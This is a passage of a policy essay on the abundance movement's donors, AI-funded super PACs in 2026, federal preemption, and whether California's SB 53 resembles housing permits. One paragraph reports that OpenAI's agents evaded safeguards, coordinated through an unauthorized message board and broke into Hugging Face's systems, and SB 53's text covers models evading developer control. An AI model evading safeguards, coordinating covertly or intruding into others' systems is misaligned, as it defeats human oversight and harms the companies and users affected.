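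The money comes from a few very rich people, most of them in technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation launched by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, set up a $120 million fund for abundance and growth. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe contributed half. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* presents the foundation's announcement as a sign that dislike of excessive procedure had spread well beyond conservatives. Open Philanthropy wrote that the growth of regulation, even when well-intentioned, was "artificially creating scarcity, raising costs and slowing progress."

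That sentence leaves the foundation more open to the accelerationists' charge than to the left's. The sentence makes the broad version of the abundance argument, and the foundation has also funded work on AI safety rules.

The Recoding America Fund, led by the government-reform advocate Jennifer Pahlka, is another $120 million project. The first fund runs for three years and the second for six, so together they come to about $60 million a year, slightly less than the $64 million The American Prospect reported.

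John Arnold is the donor who best fits the left's account. He made his fortune in energy trading, and his organization, Arnold Ventures, funds abundance research and journalism. He also sits on the board of Meta, which The New Republic says he joined to advise on energy for data centers. Arnold therefore helps fund a movement for faster energy permits while overseeing a company that wants them. That is a conflict of interest even if he sincerely supports permitting reform, but it is much weaker evidence of his views on testing AI models.

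Two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance, also sponsored Abundance 2025. The Chamber of Progress takes money from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, among others, and one of its analysts dismissed SB 53 as a law about paperwork. So an opponent of an AI safety law helped pay for the movement's main event. But the law's author was a favorite of the movement, which makes it hard to treat the sponsors' views as the movement's own.

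In June 2026, The American Prospect published two fundraising documents from the Abundance Network, a group founded by Zack Rosen and Misha Chellam that organizes wealthy donors for local and state politics. Rosen, a software founder, had earlier helped start California YIMBY. One document describes commitments of $260 million a year for abundance organizing, with $120 million from Arnold, $100 million from former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and $40 million from Moskovitz.

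Rosen confirmed that the documents were genuine, but he told the magazine that the total was an estimate, that Arnold's share was wrong, and that actual grants were "probably closer to $40M." He did not explain the difference or say whether the other two figures were right. The Moskovitz figure may not be separate money, since his foundation's abundance fund also comes to $40 million a year and Collison pays for half of it. The larger total is therefore better evidence of what Rosen wanted donors to believe than of what the movement spends.

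The documents are more reliable on matters Rosen knew directly. He wrote that Moskovitz, Collison, Mark Zuckerberg and the technology founder Ken Duda supplied more than 80% of California YIMBY's funding. He also wrote that the Abundance Network built its San Francisco operation with Wiener's policy and political team, and five of the six key staff he listed came from Wiener's circle. These details count against Trembath's description, at least for the part of the movement closest to Wiener. Early YIMBYs organized themselves, but technology money turned their movement into a professional lobby.

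Rosen is open about this. *Abundant California*, the Abundance Network's updated version of one memo, argues that business leaders have a duty to help rebuild public institutions, as Rosen says they did in the early twentieth century. He tells donors to seek a small political advantage and sustain it for decades, and says he wants it for "majoritarian goals." The case for such donors is reasonable in housing, where the future tenants of unbuilt apartments rarely organize.

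The released memo begins with housing, energy and transportation and asks for nothing on AI regulation, but Rosen's group updated it after the leak, so the omission proves little. In a more telling passage, Rosen estimates that finishing California's housing reforms will take another seven years, but only three or four if more rich donors and the government relations teams at Google, Meta and Apple join in. A movement that hopes for their help has a reason to avoid angering them. This makes the critics' fear of quiet influence plausible, although nothing in the memo shows that anyone at California YIMBY softened a position on AI.

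Funding also does not show what each recipient believes. A spokesperson for The New York Times, Klein's employer, told The American Prospect that Klein had no paid relationship with the Abundance Network and had spoken at its events for free. Steve Teles, who is also named in the fundraising documents, had not known he was in them but said he was "honored."

### One philanthropy and two opposite stories

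The American Prospect's 2024 article treated Open Philanthropy as a link between abundance and the AI industry. Its evidence included the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dean Ball, writing in Pirate Wires the same year, used Open Philanthropy's grants to argue that people who fear AI had captured Wiener.

Ball called the foundation the "money arm" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. By his count, it had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047 and, he said, more or less drafted it. It had also given about $5 million to YIMBY causes. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that Newsom signed in 2021. Ball concluded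 that years of cooperation on housing had opened Wiener to effective altruists' views on AI.

The left's story and Ball's cannot both be the main explanation of Wiener's record. If the foundation's money bought his views on AI, it bought support for regulation, so its housing grants were not part of a scheme to free AI companies from rules. If technology money bought leniency, he had no reason to introduce SB 1047, his AI safety bill.

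The grants show that the foundation's leaders thought both causes worth supporting, and they help explain how people in the two fields met. They may also explain why a legislator heard from one group of experts before another. Ball complains that only AI safety groups showed up in the early debate, and showing up is easier for a group that can pay staff.

But donors look for people who already agree with them, so a grant followed by agreement does not prove that the grant caused it. Wiener won his seat as a YIMBY in 2016, a year before Rosen and his partners founded California YIMBY. On AI, a detail in Ball's own article weakens his theory. A lawyer at the Center for AI Safety explained that it had set up a lobbying arm after "lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener." The experts may still have shaped Wiener's views, but he was already interested when he went to them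 for help.

Cases where a politician acts against a donor's interests are more informative. Zuckerberg helped fund California YIMBY, and Meta publishes powerful downloadable models. Ball thought SB 1047 would gradually end such releases of frontier models. Wiener kept pursuing the bill, so Zuckerberg's housing money evidently did not buy Meta an exemption. Ball's theory is harder to test this way because the foundation's AI grants and Wiener's AI bill had much the same purpose.

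Even a complete record of the grants could not show whether the two causes are compatible, because one foundation can fund contradictory projects and compatible projects can have different donors.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

In 2026 AI companies and their investors spent money on elections, on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and promised to oppose politicians who "stifle innovation," as Fortune (2025) reported. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

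Bores received the most attention. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while committees that favor AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). City & State (2026), citing Politico's count, put the support at about $18 million, including money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributes roughly $13 million of that support to the Public First network.

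Bores still lost. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led him 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda and told both AI camps that he would take no instructions from them, so his win should not be read as a victory for deregulation. He had also been the favorite, with $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Axios likewise warned against treating the result as a simple success for AI money.

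Abundance donors helped pay for both Bores's campaign and the attacks on it, which fits neither story about abundance. Larsen and Bloomberg have both given heavily to the Abundance Network, but they backed opposing candidates in this race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, and lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among the donors to Leading the Future. Lonsdale chairs the Cicero Institute, which is on Inclusive Abundance's list of abundance organizations.

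Wiener had far more money behind him than his opponent, Connie Chan. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in spending for him and $5 million for her, from all kinds of donors. The AI industry's part includes another $3 million that Public First Action reportedly put behind him in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*).

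A federal filing also links AI safety money to abundance. Abundant Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the super PAC received $500,000 from Public First Action in April, nearly half of the $1.04 million it had raised in 2026 by mid-May. The investor Michael Moritz gave $100,000. In August the super PAC reported spending $126,054 on mail that named Wiener (Abundant Future, 2026).

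Wiener seems to have avoided the kind of attack that Bores faced, at least before California's primary on June 2. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg later that month that New York's primary was the only race so far in which the two AI camps had fought each other. He thought Leading the Future also wanted other politicians to expect trouble if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

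Individual employees also donated. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, favoring candidates such as Bores and Wiener. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

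A Public First spokesman said Anthropic had restricted its $20 million corporate gift to educating the public about AI policy, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic therefore did not directly buy campaign advertisements with that money, but a group that has $20 million for education can spend its other donations on elections. Public First Action does not disclose its other donors.

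Wiener and Bores, the two best-known abundance liberals who have written AI safety laws, drew their AI support from people who wanted such laws. This does not look like an industry rewarding abundance politicians for sparing it from regulation. Most of this money also arrived after California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed the RAISE Act, so the spending cannot explain why Wiener and Bores wrote those laws.

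Antimonopoly critics can still object that a large AI company should not help choose the people who will regulate its rivals. A company that already keeps the voluntary commitments behind SB 53 has less to lose from the law than a competitor that doesn't. Wiener will vote on federal AI laws after benefiting from a group that Anthropic helped fund. His critics would do better to watch whether he supports rules that burden Anthropic than to keep treating him as an ally of deregulation.

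The November results are weak evidence of what voters want from AI policy. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate. Technology-funded committees mostly won in California, but KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that they mainly backed Democrats in safe seats. In Blue Rose Research polling cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

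### Who wanted Washington to override the states

Preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject, is a better test of the left's charge than donations are, because it offered a direct way to lift the rules for AI companies. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected it. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and in June 2026 the progressive group Demand Progress warned that he and congressional leaders were again trying to ban state AI laws (Common Dreams' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026)).

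In March 2025, before any of this, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy and its energy policy lead asked for an executive order declaring that AI regulation would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led." Their *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) also proposed federal laws to preempt restrictive state rules. One option would have limited developers' liability when other people misuse their models, and another would have exempted developers from further rules if they followed a short list of practices. They also wanted to rename the federal AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute. A notice on the comment says that the views are Chilson and Smith's own.

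Two of Chilson and Smith's requests show what selective deregulation might look like. They wanted agencies to advise on when a state's AI laws should cost it federal money, including funds for chip factories and broadband. They also wanted federal agencies to prioritize permits for projects in states with "AI-friendly" rules, so a wind farm in California could wait behind one in Texas because California had passed SB 53. Klein and Thompson's case for clean energy gives no reason to slow a wind farm over its state's AI policy. Critics on the left are right about this proposal, because it would use faster permits to reward states for leaving AI companies alone.

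Wiener, by contrast, called it "absurd" and "outrageous" in February 2026 for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He accused the administration of protecting companies that supported it. But he did not object to national rules as such and said SB 53 would make a good federal standard. He also predicted that third-party audits, which he had dropped from SB 53, could return under California's next governor.

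| Person or group | Position on overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | In favor: Chilson and Smith asked for an executive order and federal legislation |
| Scott Wiener | Against the 2025 order, but open to a federal standard based on SB 53 |
| Alex Bores | Distrusts the industry's calls for a national framework, which he thinks mean no regulation |
| Klein, Thompson, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation | No statement on the subject in the Revolving Door Project's collection of their remarks on AI |
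| Leading the Future (an industry group outside the movement) | Wants Congress to take the lead |

The Revolving Door Project's collection includes no call from these writers and groups to abolish state AI laws. That is some evidence that they made none, since the project's researchers were looking for damaging quotations. It does not show that they opposed preemption, and silence from people with so much influence among Democrats may have suited the industry. Leading the Future told Brown and colleagues that it supports AI regulation if Congress leads. Its Republican-facing affiliate, American Mission, spends chiefly to promote federal rules that would override stronger state protections, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks such spending.

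Preemption also raises a problem for Wiener that his left-wing critics have mostly ignored. His housing laws take power away from cities, so supporters of the moratorium can ask why California may stop a suburb from refusing apartments but Congress may not stop California from regulating AI. Wiener complained that Washington had put nothing in place of the state laws, but this only partly answers the objection, because much of what his housing laws do is remove local limits.

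The reason for overriding suburbs gives Wiener a better answer. A suburb that refuses to build harms people who live elsewhere, so a government that represents those people has grounds to step in. State AI laws also affect people elsewhere. SB 1047 would have bound companies in Miami, whose voters had no say in it. That is a good argument for a federal law, and Wiener accepts one. But a dangerous model can also harm people across state lines, and banning state rules without federal rules to replace them would leave every state exposed.

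## How abundance liberals defend holding both views

In a February 2024 interview, Albergotti mentioned the accelerationists who had supported Scott Wiener's housing bills. This gave Wiener an early chance to explain how his housing and AI bills fit together, but he instead described nearly a year of meetings about SB 1047 and the changes he had made after hearing from people on all sides. He had come closer to an argument earlier in the interview, when he said AI innovation "is not inconsistent with AI safety" because a lack of safety would undermine public confidence in AI. That may reconcile safety with innovation, but it doesn't address housing, where Wiener's opponents also say they only want a little more care.

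### Wiener's own answers

In July 2024 Wiener stressed to Piper that SB 1047 demanded little. He had rejected strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from its product even if it took care, though he said most products were subject to it. Developers would have to test for catastrophic risks and try to reduce any they found, but not eliminate them. He also drew a lesson from data privacy, where he thought lawmakers had failed to act early on an obvious problem. California eventually passed a privacy law despite warnings that it would destroy innovation.

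Wiener repeated much of this a month later in the podcast interview *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He added that eliminating risk can have "its own very bad consequences, like undermining innovation." The remark would fit in one of his housing speeches, and it commits him to weighing the harm AI rules can do as well as the dangers they address.

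Wiener relied most on the companies' own promises. The large developers had told the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would test their models, and he said the bill only held them to it. This is decent evidence that companies can afford the tests. But YIMBYs would still object if a city required every builder to provide the parking that most already plan, because a few buildings could do without it. Wiener also wanted the promises to be binding because some labs took safety less seriously than others. That matters only if a careless lab could do serious harm, and the promises don't show that it could.

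Scott Wiener expressed both views in an October 2025 conversation, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that SB 1047 was a liability law, while SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Under SB 53, a company with no safety policy can say so, but Wiener expects embarrassment to keep most companies from doing that. When the law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked how CalCompute could avoid the fate of California's high-speed rail line, Wiener answered that the state has a way of "erecting unnecessary obstacles just because." He called it humiliating that Texas and Florida, whose governments he described as climate deniers, produce more clean energy than California.

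Wiener needs some way to tell which procedures are "unnecessary," because people who defend a procedure nearly always think it is necessary.

Two other laws that came up in the interview suggest that he didn't invent the distinction to excuse SB 53. As a San Francisco supervisor, he wrote a law requiring health warnings on ads for sugary drinks, which the city repealed because it was losing in court. As a state senator, he made large corporations disclose their carbon emissions. He seems to have believed for years that companies should tell the public about harms they may cause, and also that neighbors should not be able to block apartments. However, holding this distinction for years doesn't mean he has a good reason for it.

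### Which goods should be abundant

Abundance liberals could defend holding both views by citing Ezra Klein's short definition of abundance. On the podcast Talk Easy's *Ezra Klein's Call for 'Abundance' in America*, he said that "we need to build and invent more of what we need," and gave housing as his first example. On this account, the abundance program is a list of goods that people lack, and a rule is bad if it keeps one of them scarce. The program doesn't cover other rules, so SB 53 would conflict with it only if the law made one of those goods scarce. Klein and Thompson also want government to do some things itself, such as employing its own engineers on high-speed rail.

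This is a good answer to anyone who thinks abundance just means fewer rules, but a more careful accelerationist will say that AI belongs on the list. Klein's definition includes inventing things, and Wiener himself told Piper that AI might bring a cure for cancer and breakthroughs in clean energy. A safety law that delayed those would keep needed goods scarce, much as zoning does. Finding out whether it would requires looking at the burdens the law imposes.

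Thompson also described the goal more broadly in his Lawfare interview, where he said he sees abundance as being about freedom, including "the freedom to live where you want to live." A libertarian could easily extend that to the freedom to build an AI model.

Housing opponents can also list goods that are scarce in dense cities, such as quiet streets, sunlight and parking. Abundance liberals have an independent reason to put homes first, because high rents show how badly people want them. Unless they have a similar reason in the case of AI, they are only restating their conclusion when they say that abundance was never about AI safety rules.

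### Whether rules make people trust AI

Wiener's remark about public confidence leads to a different argument, that safety rules help AI spread. This follows if people will not accept a technology they think is dangerous, and the rules either prevent accidents or reassure the public. Supporters made this claim for SB 53 in a press release from the California State Senate. The head of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network said smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. Darius Emrani, a former autonomous vehicle engineer who runs a platform for builders of AI agents, said transparency had made self-driving cars safer. Both already supported the bill, and neither offered data.

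Polls also don't show whether Californians use AI more once they have safety rules. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that support for SB 1047 had approached 80% statewide and was higher among technology workers. Frazier replied that polling on AI was like asking people whether quasars will end the world. Even if the polls were accurate, they would show only that Californians want safety rules. A month after SB 53 took effect, Broadband Breakfast reported Wiener as saying that it was too soon to judge the law.

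City planners can make the same argument about trust for public hearings, since residents may be more willing to accept a new building if someone listens to them first. YIMBYs answer that hearings mostly give opponents a place to organize. They may be right, and Wiener may be right that disclosure works better for AI. Both claims are predictions about how people react to a particular procedure, whereas a general appeal to trust would justify the hearings as well as the AI laws.

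### Safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford makes a more ambitious argument in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. He addresses it to readers who support technology and feel angry or disgusted when they hear predictions of AI doom. Crawford belongs to progress studies, a movement whose members study how science and technology have improved life and want them to improve it faster. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with Crawford, Clara Collier notes that this movement and effective altruism share an interest in how to steer technological progress.

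Crawford describes safety as one of the things progress has produced. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. Engineers and doctors fixed such problems by learning from each disaster, which worked, but only after people had died. During the twentieth century, the public began to demand more testing in advance. Crawford thinks this was rational because people whose lives are already fairly safe have more to lose from a dangerous new product. He sees working out how to make AI safe as part of inventing it, just as seat belts were part of inventing the car.

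Crawford concedes that safety has been used to block progress, calling it "a favorite weapon of anyone who opposes any new technology." He says that people with sincere fears often end up allied with businesses that want to keep out competitors, and he blames excessive caution for stunting nuclear power and delaying lifesaving medical treatments. He also has a political reason for taking AI risks seriously. The public is already worried, and if nobody offers a plan that lets development continue, he expects governments to choose one that stops it.

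Some readers of The Roots of Progress newsletter thought Crawford was arguing with people who do not exist. One wrote that hardly anyone wants no safety at all, and that the real complaint was about "too much safety too soon." Another said that nobody can tell in advance what the risks of a new technology will be. Crawford replied that good engineering, including containment structures, was part of the reason nobody died in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He said the mistake with nuclear power was a review and approval system in which regulators had no incentive to weigh costs against benefits.

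That reply is more useful than the general claim that safety is part of progress, which a neighborhood association could also use to oppose new housing. It distinguishes people who want to make something safer from people who want the power to refuse it. For example, a neighbor who asks for a second fire stair wants a safer building, while one who wants another year of hearings about the building's height wants the power to refuse it. Most YIMBYs don't object to fire codes in principle.

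But Crawford does not apply the distinction consistently. He lists drug trials next to seat belts as examples of safety done right, but in the United States a regulator uses those trials to decide whether a drug can be sold. He needs to explain why requiring approval works tolerably for drugs and badly for reactors, or admit that it does damage in both cases. His essay also doesn't endorse any particular AI law, and in the newsletter discussion he agreed that centralizing control of AI or pausing its development would be bad. Wiener can cite him to support testing and disclosure, but not to support everything Wiener has asked for since.

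### Larger and less familiar harms

The most obvious defense is that AI is more dangerous than an apartment building. A new building may bring traffic, noise and shade, which cities have long dealt with and which mainly affect people nearby. A frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the victims could live anywhere. SB 1047 concerned harm on that scale. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2024 that the bill covered chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and cyberattacks that cause more than $500 million in damage.

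Samuel Hammond applies this reasoning from the political right in a list of theses he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation before the 2024 election. He says a person can be an accelerationist about "virtually every domain," including housing, transportation and health care, and still worry about advanced AI. By itself, this shows only that some people hold both views.

In the surrounding theses, Hammond argues that "accelerate or decelerate" is a bad way to describe the choice, because innovation is more like a search along branching paths than movement along a line. The path a society takes may matter more than its speed, except that going very fast leaves less time to change course. A city can approve many more apartments without committing to a path it cannot leave. Hammond thinks building AI with human-level general ability carries "singular risks," and that creating a superintelligence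 would be inherently dangerous.

Hammond also has an argument for people who doubt that such systems are close. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defense, to require disclosures from leading AI developers. Hammond called this prudent because of its "option value." If the government knows what the most capable models can do, it can respond quickly if they prove dangerous, and it has lost little if they don't. He thought safety tests and disclosures would cost a company very little compared with the computing bill for a training run of more than $100 million. He also warned that rules on how people use AI, which many opponents of SB 1047 preferred, often affect far more businesses than rules aimed at a few large developers.

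Hammond is still an awkward ally for Wiener, because he considers most proposed AI regulation premature and would combine narrow oversight of the leading labs with deregulation almost everywhere else. He also told states to avoid creating an "incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations." His theses are a better argument for a federal version of SB 53 than for the California law.

These defenses assume that the danger is real. Wiener has usually supported that assumption by pointing to more familiar risks. When Frazier asked him in 2024 how likely he thought an AI doomsday was, he gave no number, said "I'm not a doomer," and talked about criminals who already try to shut down power grids and banks. By September 2026 he had stronger evidence. According to the California State Senate, the letter he wrote with Bores and Didech followed reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated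 through an unauthorized message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

Fears about superintelligence are harder to check. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) takes these fears seriously and explains why they persuade so few skeptics. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence. And people who think of a plausible route are sensibly reluctant to publish it. But YIMBYs have learned to distrust objections that nobody can check. Wiener's concern about cyberattacks is easier to defend, because companies and governments can measure whether a model can break into a network.

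### Every opponent of building has a special case

Housing opponents also say that their case is different, and that a particular street, hillside or historic laundromat needs special protection. Wiener's transit housing law, SB 79, overrides such objections, as Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (2025) explains. He can hardly justify an exception for AI with reasoning that would have defeated his own bill.

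AI's novelty and its potential to harm people far away aren't enough to justify safety laws. Crawford describes a commentator in 1820s Britain who thought eighteen to twenty miles an hour was much too fast for a train and hoped Parliament would set the limit at eight or nine. He was objecting to something new, since no passenger locomotive service existed anywhere at the time. Opponents of nuclear power had a better case, because radiation can spread a long way and last a long time, but many abundance liberals think the rules that came from those fears were a disaster. Someone who defends AI safety laws only on these two grounds has to explain why the same defense fails for nuclear power.

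A better defense applies to AI companies the reason for overriding suburbs, which is that suburbs' decisions harm outsiders who have no vote in them. When a company releases a model that can help design a pathogen, most of the people at risk are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Nielsen argues that institutions can supply too much safety or too little, and that markets will not supply some kinds at all. An abundance liberal can therefore support SB 79 because suburbs protect themselves too much and harm outsiders by doing so, and support SB 53 because AI companies do too little to protect outsiders.

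Neighbors are outsiders too, since a builder and a future tenant can make a deal that leaves somebody else's garden in the shade. So the defense also has to consider what people already know about the harm. If a homeowner predicts that a six-story building will ruin the neighborhood, the city can look at neighborhoods that have one. The railway commentator's fear was reasonable to raise before anybody had ridden a passenger train and much less reasonable afterward. Regulators have less evidence about frontier models, because each new one may be able to do things that earlier ones could not. If several generations of very capable models cause no serious harm, this reason for special treatment will no longer apply, and supporters of the rules should be willing to relax them.

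What the objector asks for also matters. Uncertainty about a danger is a good reason to test for it, publish the results and report accidents, but a poor reason to stop a project until someone proves it safe, because stopping the project also stops most of the experience that could settle the question. The railway commentator, for example, could have asked for brake trials. Similarly, the YIMBY movement would not have arisen if homeowners had only asked builders to publish soil surveys.

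Together these conditions exclude most of the objections that abundance liberals reject. The homeowner's objection fails the condition on evidence. The nuclear opponent's demand for a general power of refusal also fails, though a request for containment structures does not. SB 53 meets the conditions fairly easily if the risk of catastrophe is real, because it requires companies to disclose their precautions and report serious incidents. Mission Local reports that Saikat Chakrabarti has proposed requiring AI labs to get a license from a federal agency before they train models. That proposal would not meet the conditions.

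It is harder to tell whether Scott Wiener's proposed federal safety standards fit this defense. His campaign compares them to the standards "in every other safety-critical industry." Those industries include nuclear power, whose regulatory history Wiener presumably does not want to repeat. The standards would fit the defense if they specified which dangers a company had to test for, but they would work as a ban if no company knew how to meet them.

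Wiener's September letter goes further, asking companies to pace their work on more powerful models until safety research catches up. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Crawford's *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* suggested that solutionism means going ahead while keeping an eye on safety if making AI safe is fairly easy, but may mean halting until somebody knows how to proceed if it is very hard and one mistake could be fatal. Wiener's letter is closer to the second view. But its condition has no obvious end, and a housing advocate would object if a planning board attached a similar one to an apartment building. An abundance liberal who signs such a letter can still be consistent, but only by arguing that the danger is now great enough to justify delay.

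## Whether AI safety laws work like building permits

American cities give two kinds of permission to build. For a ministerial permit, an official checks the plans against written rules on things like height and fire exits, and has to approve plans that comply. For a discretionary approval, officials judge whether the project suits the neighborhood, and they can refuse one that breaks no rule. YIMBYs mostly accept ministerial permits, and Scott Wiener's first housing law, SB 35, makes cities use them. They object to discretionary approval and the environmental reviews that usually come with it, so the accelerationists' charge of inconsistency holds only if an AI safety law resembles those procedures.

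### How opponents stop a building

In California, a discretionary approval usually triggers review under CEQA. The city first checks whether the project is exempt. If it isn't, planners study its likely effects on traffic, air, noise, wildlife and so on. They can finish with a short document if they find no significant harm, or if the builder has agreed to fix any they do find. But if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the project may do significant harm, the city has to prepare a full environmental impact report. It publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, answers them in writing, and only then votes. State law sets a one-year limit for the report but allows extensions.

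Under CEQA, a city can approve a project that harms the environment if it requires feasible measures to reduce the harm and explains why the benefits outweigh the harm that remains. Opponents then usually have 30 days to sue, and they don't need to own land nearby. A judge who finds the environmental report inadequate can cancel the approval and make the city redo it. In 2025 California exempted much new housing that is in built-up areas and follows local zoning, but a building that needs its own zoning change usually still goes through the whole process.

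The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to decisions by federal agencies. It doesn't cover an ordinary apartment building unless the project uses federal money or needs a federal permit, for example to fill a wetland. Transmission lines and wind farms on federal land need a federal agency's approval, so NEPA applies to them. The agency writes an environmental assessment, or a longer environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for the assessment and two for the statement, and let a project's sponsor go to court if the agency misses them. NEPA requires the agency to study the harm but not to choose the less harmful option. Opponents can sue over the quality of the study, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies about what a study has to cover.

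Both laws therefore work mainly by requiring officials to find things out and publish them. This gives accelerationists a better argument than a comparison with zoning would. Opponents of housing in California used a duty to study and publish as one of their main tools against it, so it isn't enough for Wiener to say that SB 53 only requires companies to publish information.

CEQA's report can block a project because the city cannot vote until the report is finished, almost anyone can sue over what it leaves out, and a judge who finds a gap can cancel the approval. Without those three features, the report would still be expensive, but it would not block much.

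### Product-safety rules that require permission

Defenders of the AI laws often call them product-safety rules. A product-safety rule gives a maker a duty concerning the hazards of its product, whereas a permitting review is a process that a specific project must complete before construction can start. The two differ, but a law described as a product-safety rule may still also be a permit requirement.

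Drug approval, for example, is both a product safety rule and a permit. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and an official can refuse. The company must first complete years of trials, and review then takes roughly six to ten months once the FDA accepts the application.

In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law that let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe. Congress changed the law in 1962, and since then companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. This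 protects people from drugs like thalidomide, but some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work.

Drug approval is a kind of permit, but outsiders have less power to block it than they do with housing. It has no equivalent of the hearing where neighbors object to a housing project, and outsiders have trouble challenging an approval in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had not shown that the FDA's decisions injured them.

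Cars are dangerous too, but American carmakers can sell a new model without prior government approval. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall if it doesn't. In Europe, an authority has to approve the type of car before the company sells it. Cars pose the same hazards in both places, so an abundance liberal who says "AI is a product, not a building" still has to say which of these systems an AI safety law resembles.

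### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers," companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet this definition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

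A large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, among them how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in that case, whether it uses outside testers, and how it keeps thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The law is concerned with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

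- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Wiener has said that a company without a safety policy could simply admit it. The law's text is a little stricter, since it requires a large developer to have a framework that addresses all ten subjects. But the law sets no standard for the answers, so a company could write that it rarely uses outside testers.

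A company has to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card, the technical document AI companies commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information. The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. No agency has to read the report before the company releases the model.

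Afterward, the company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer also sends the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

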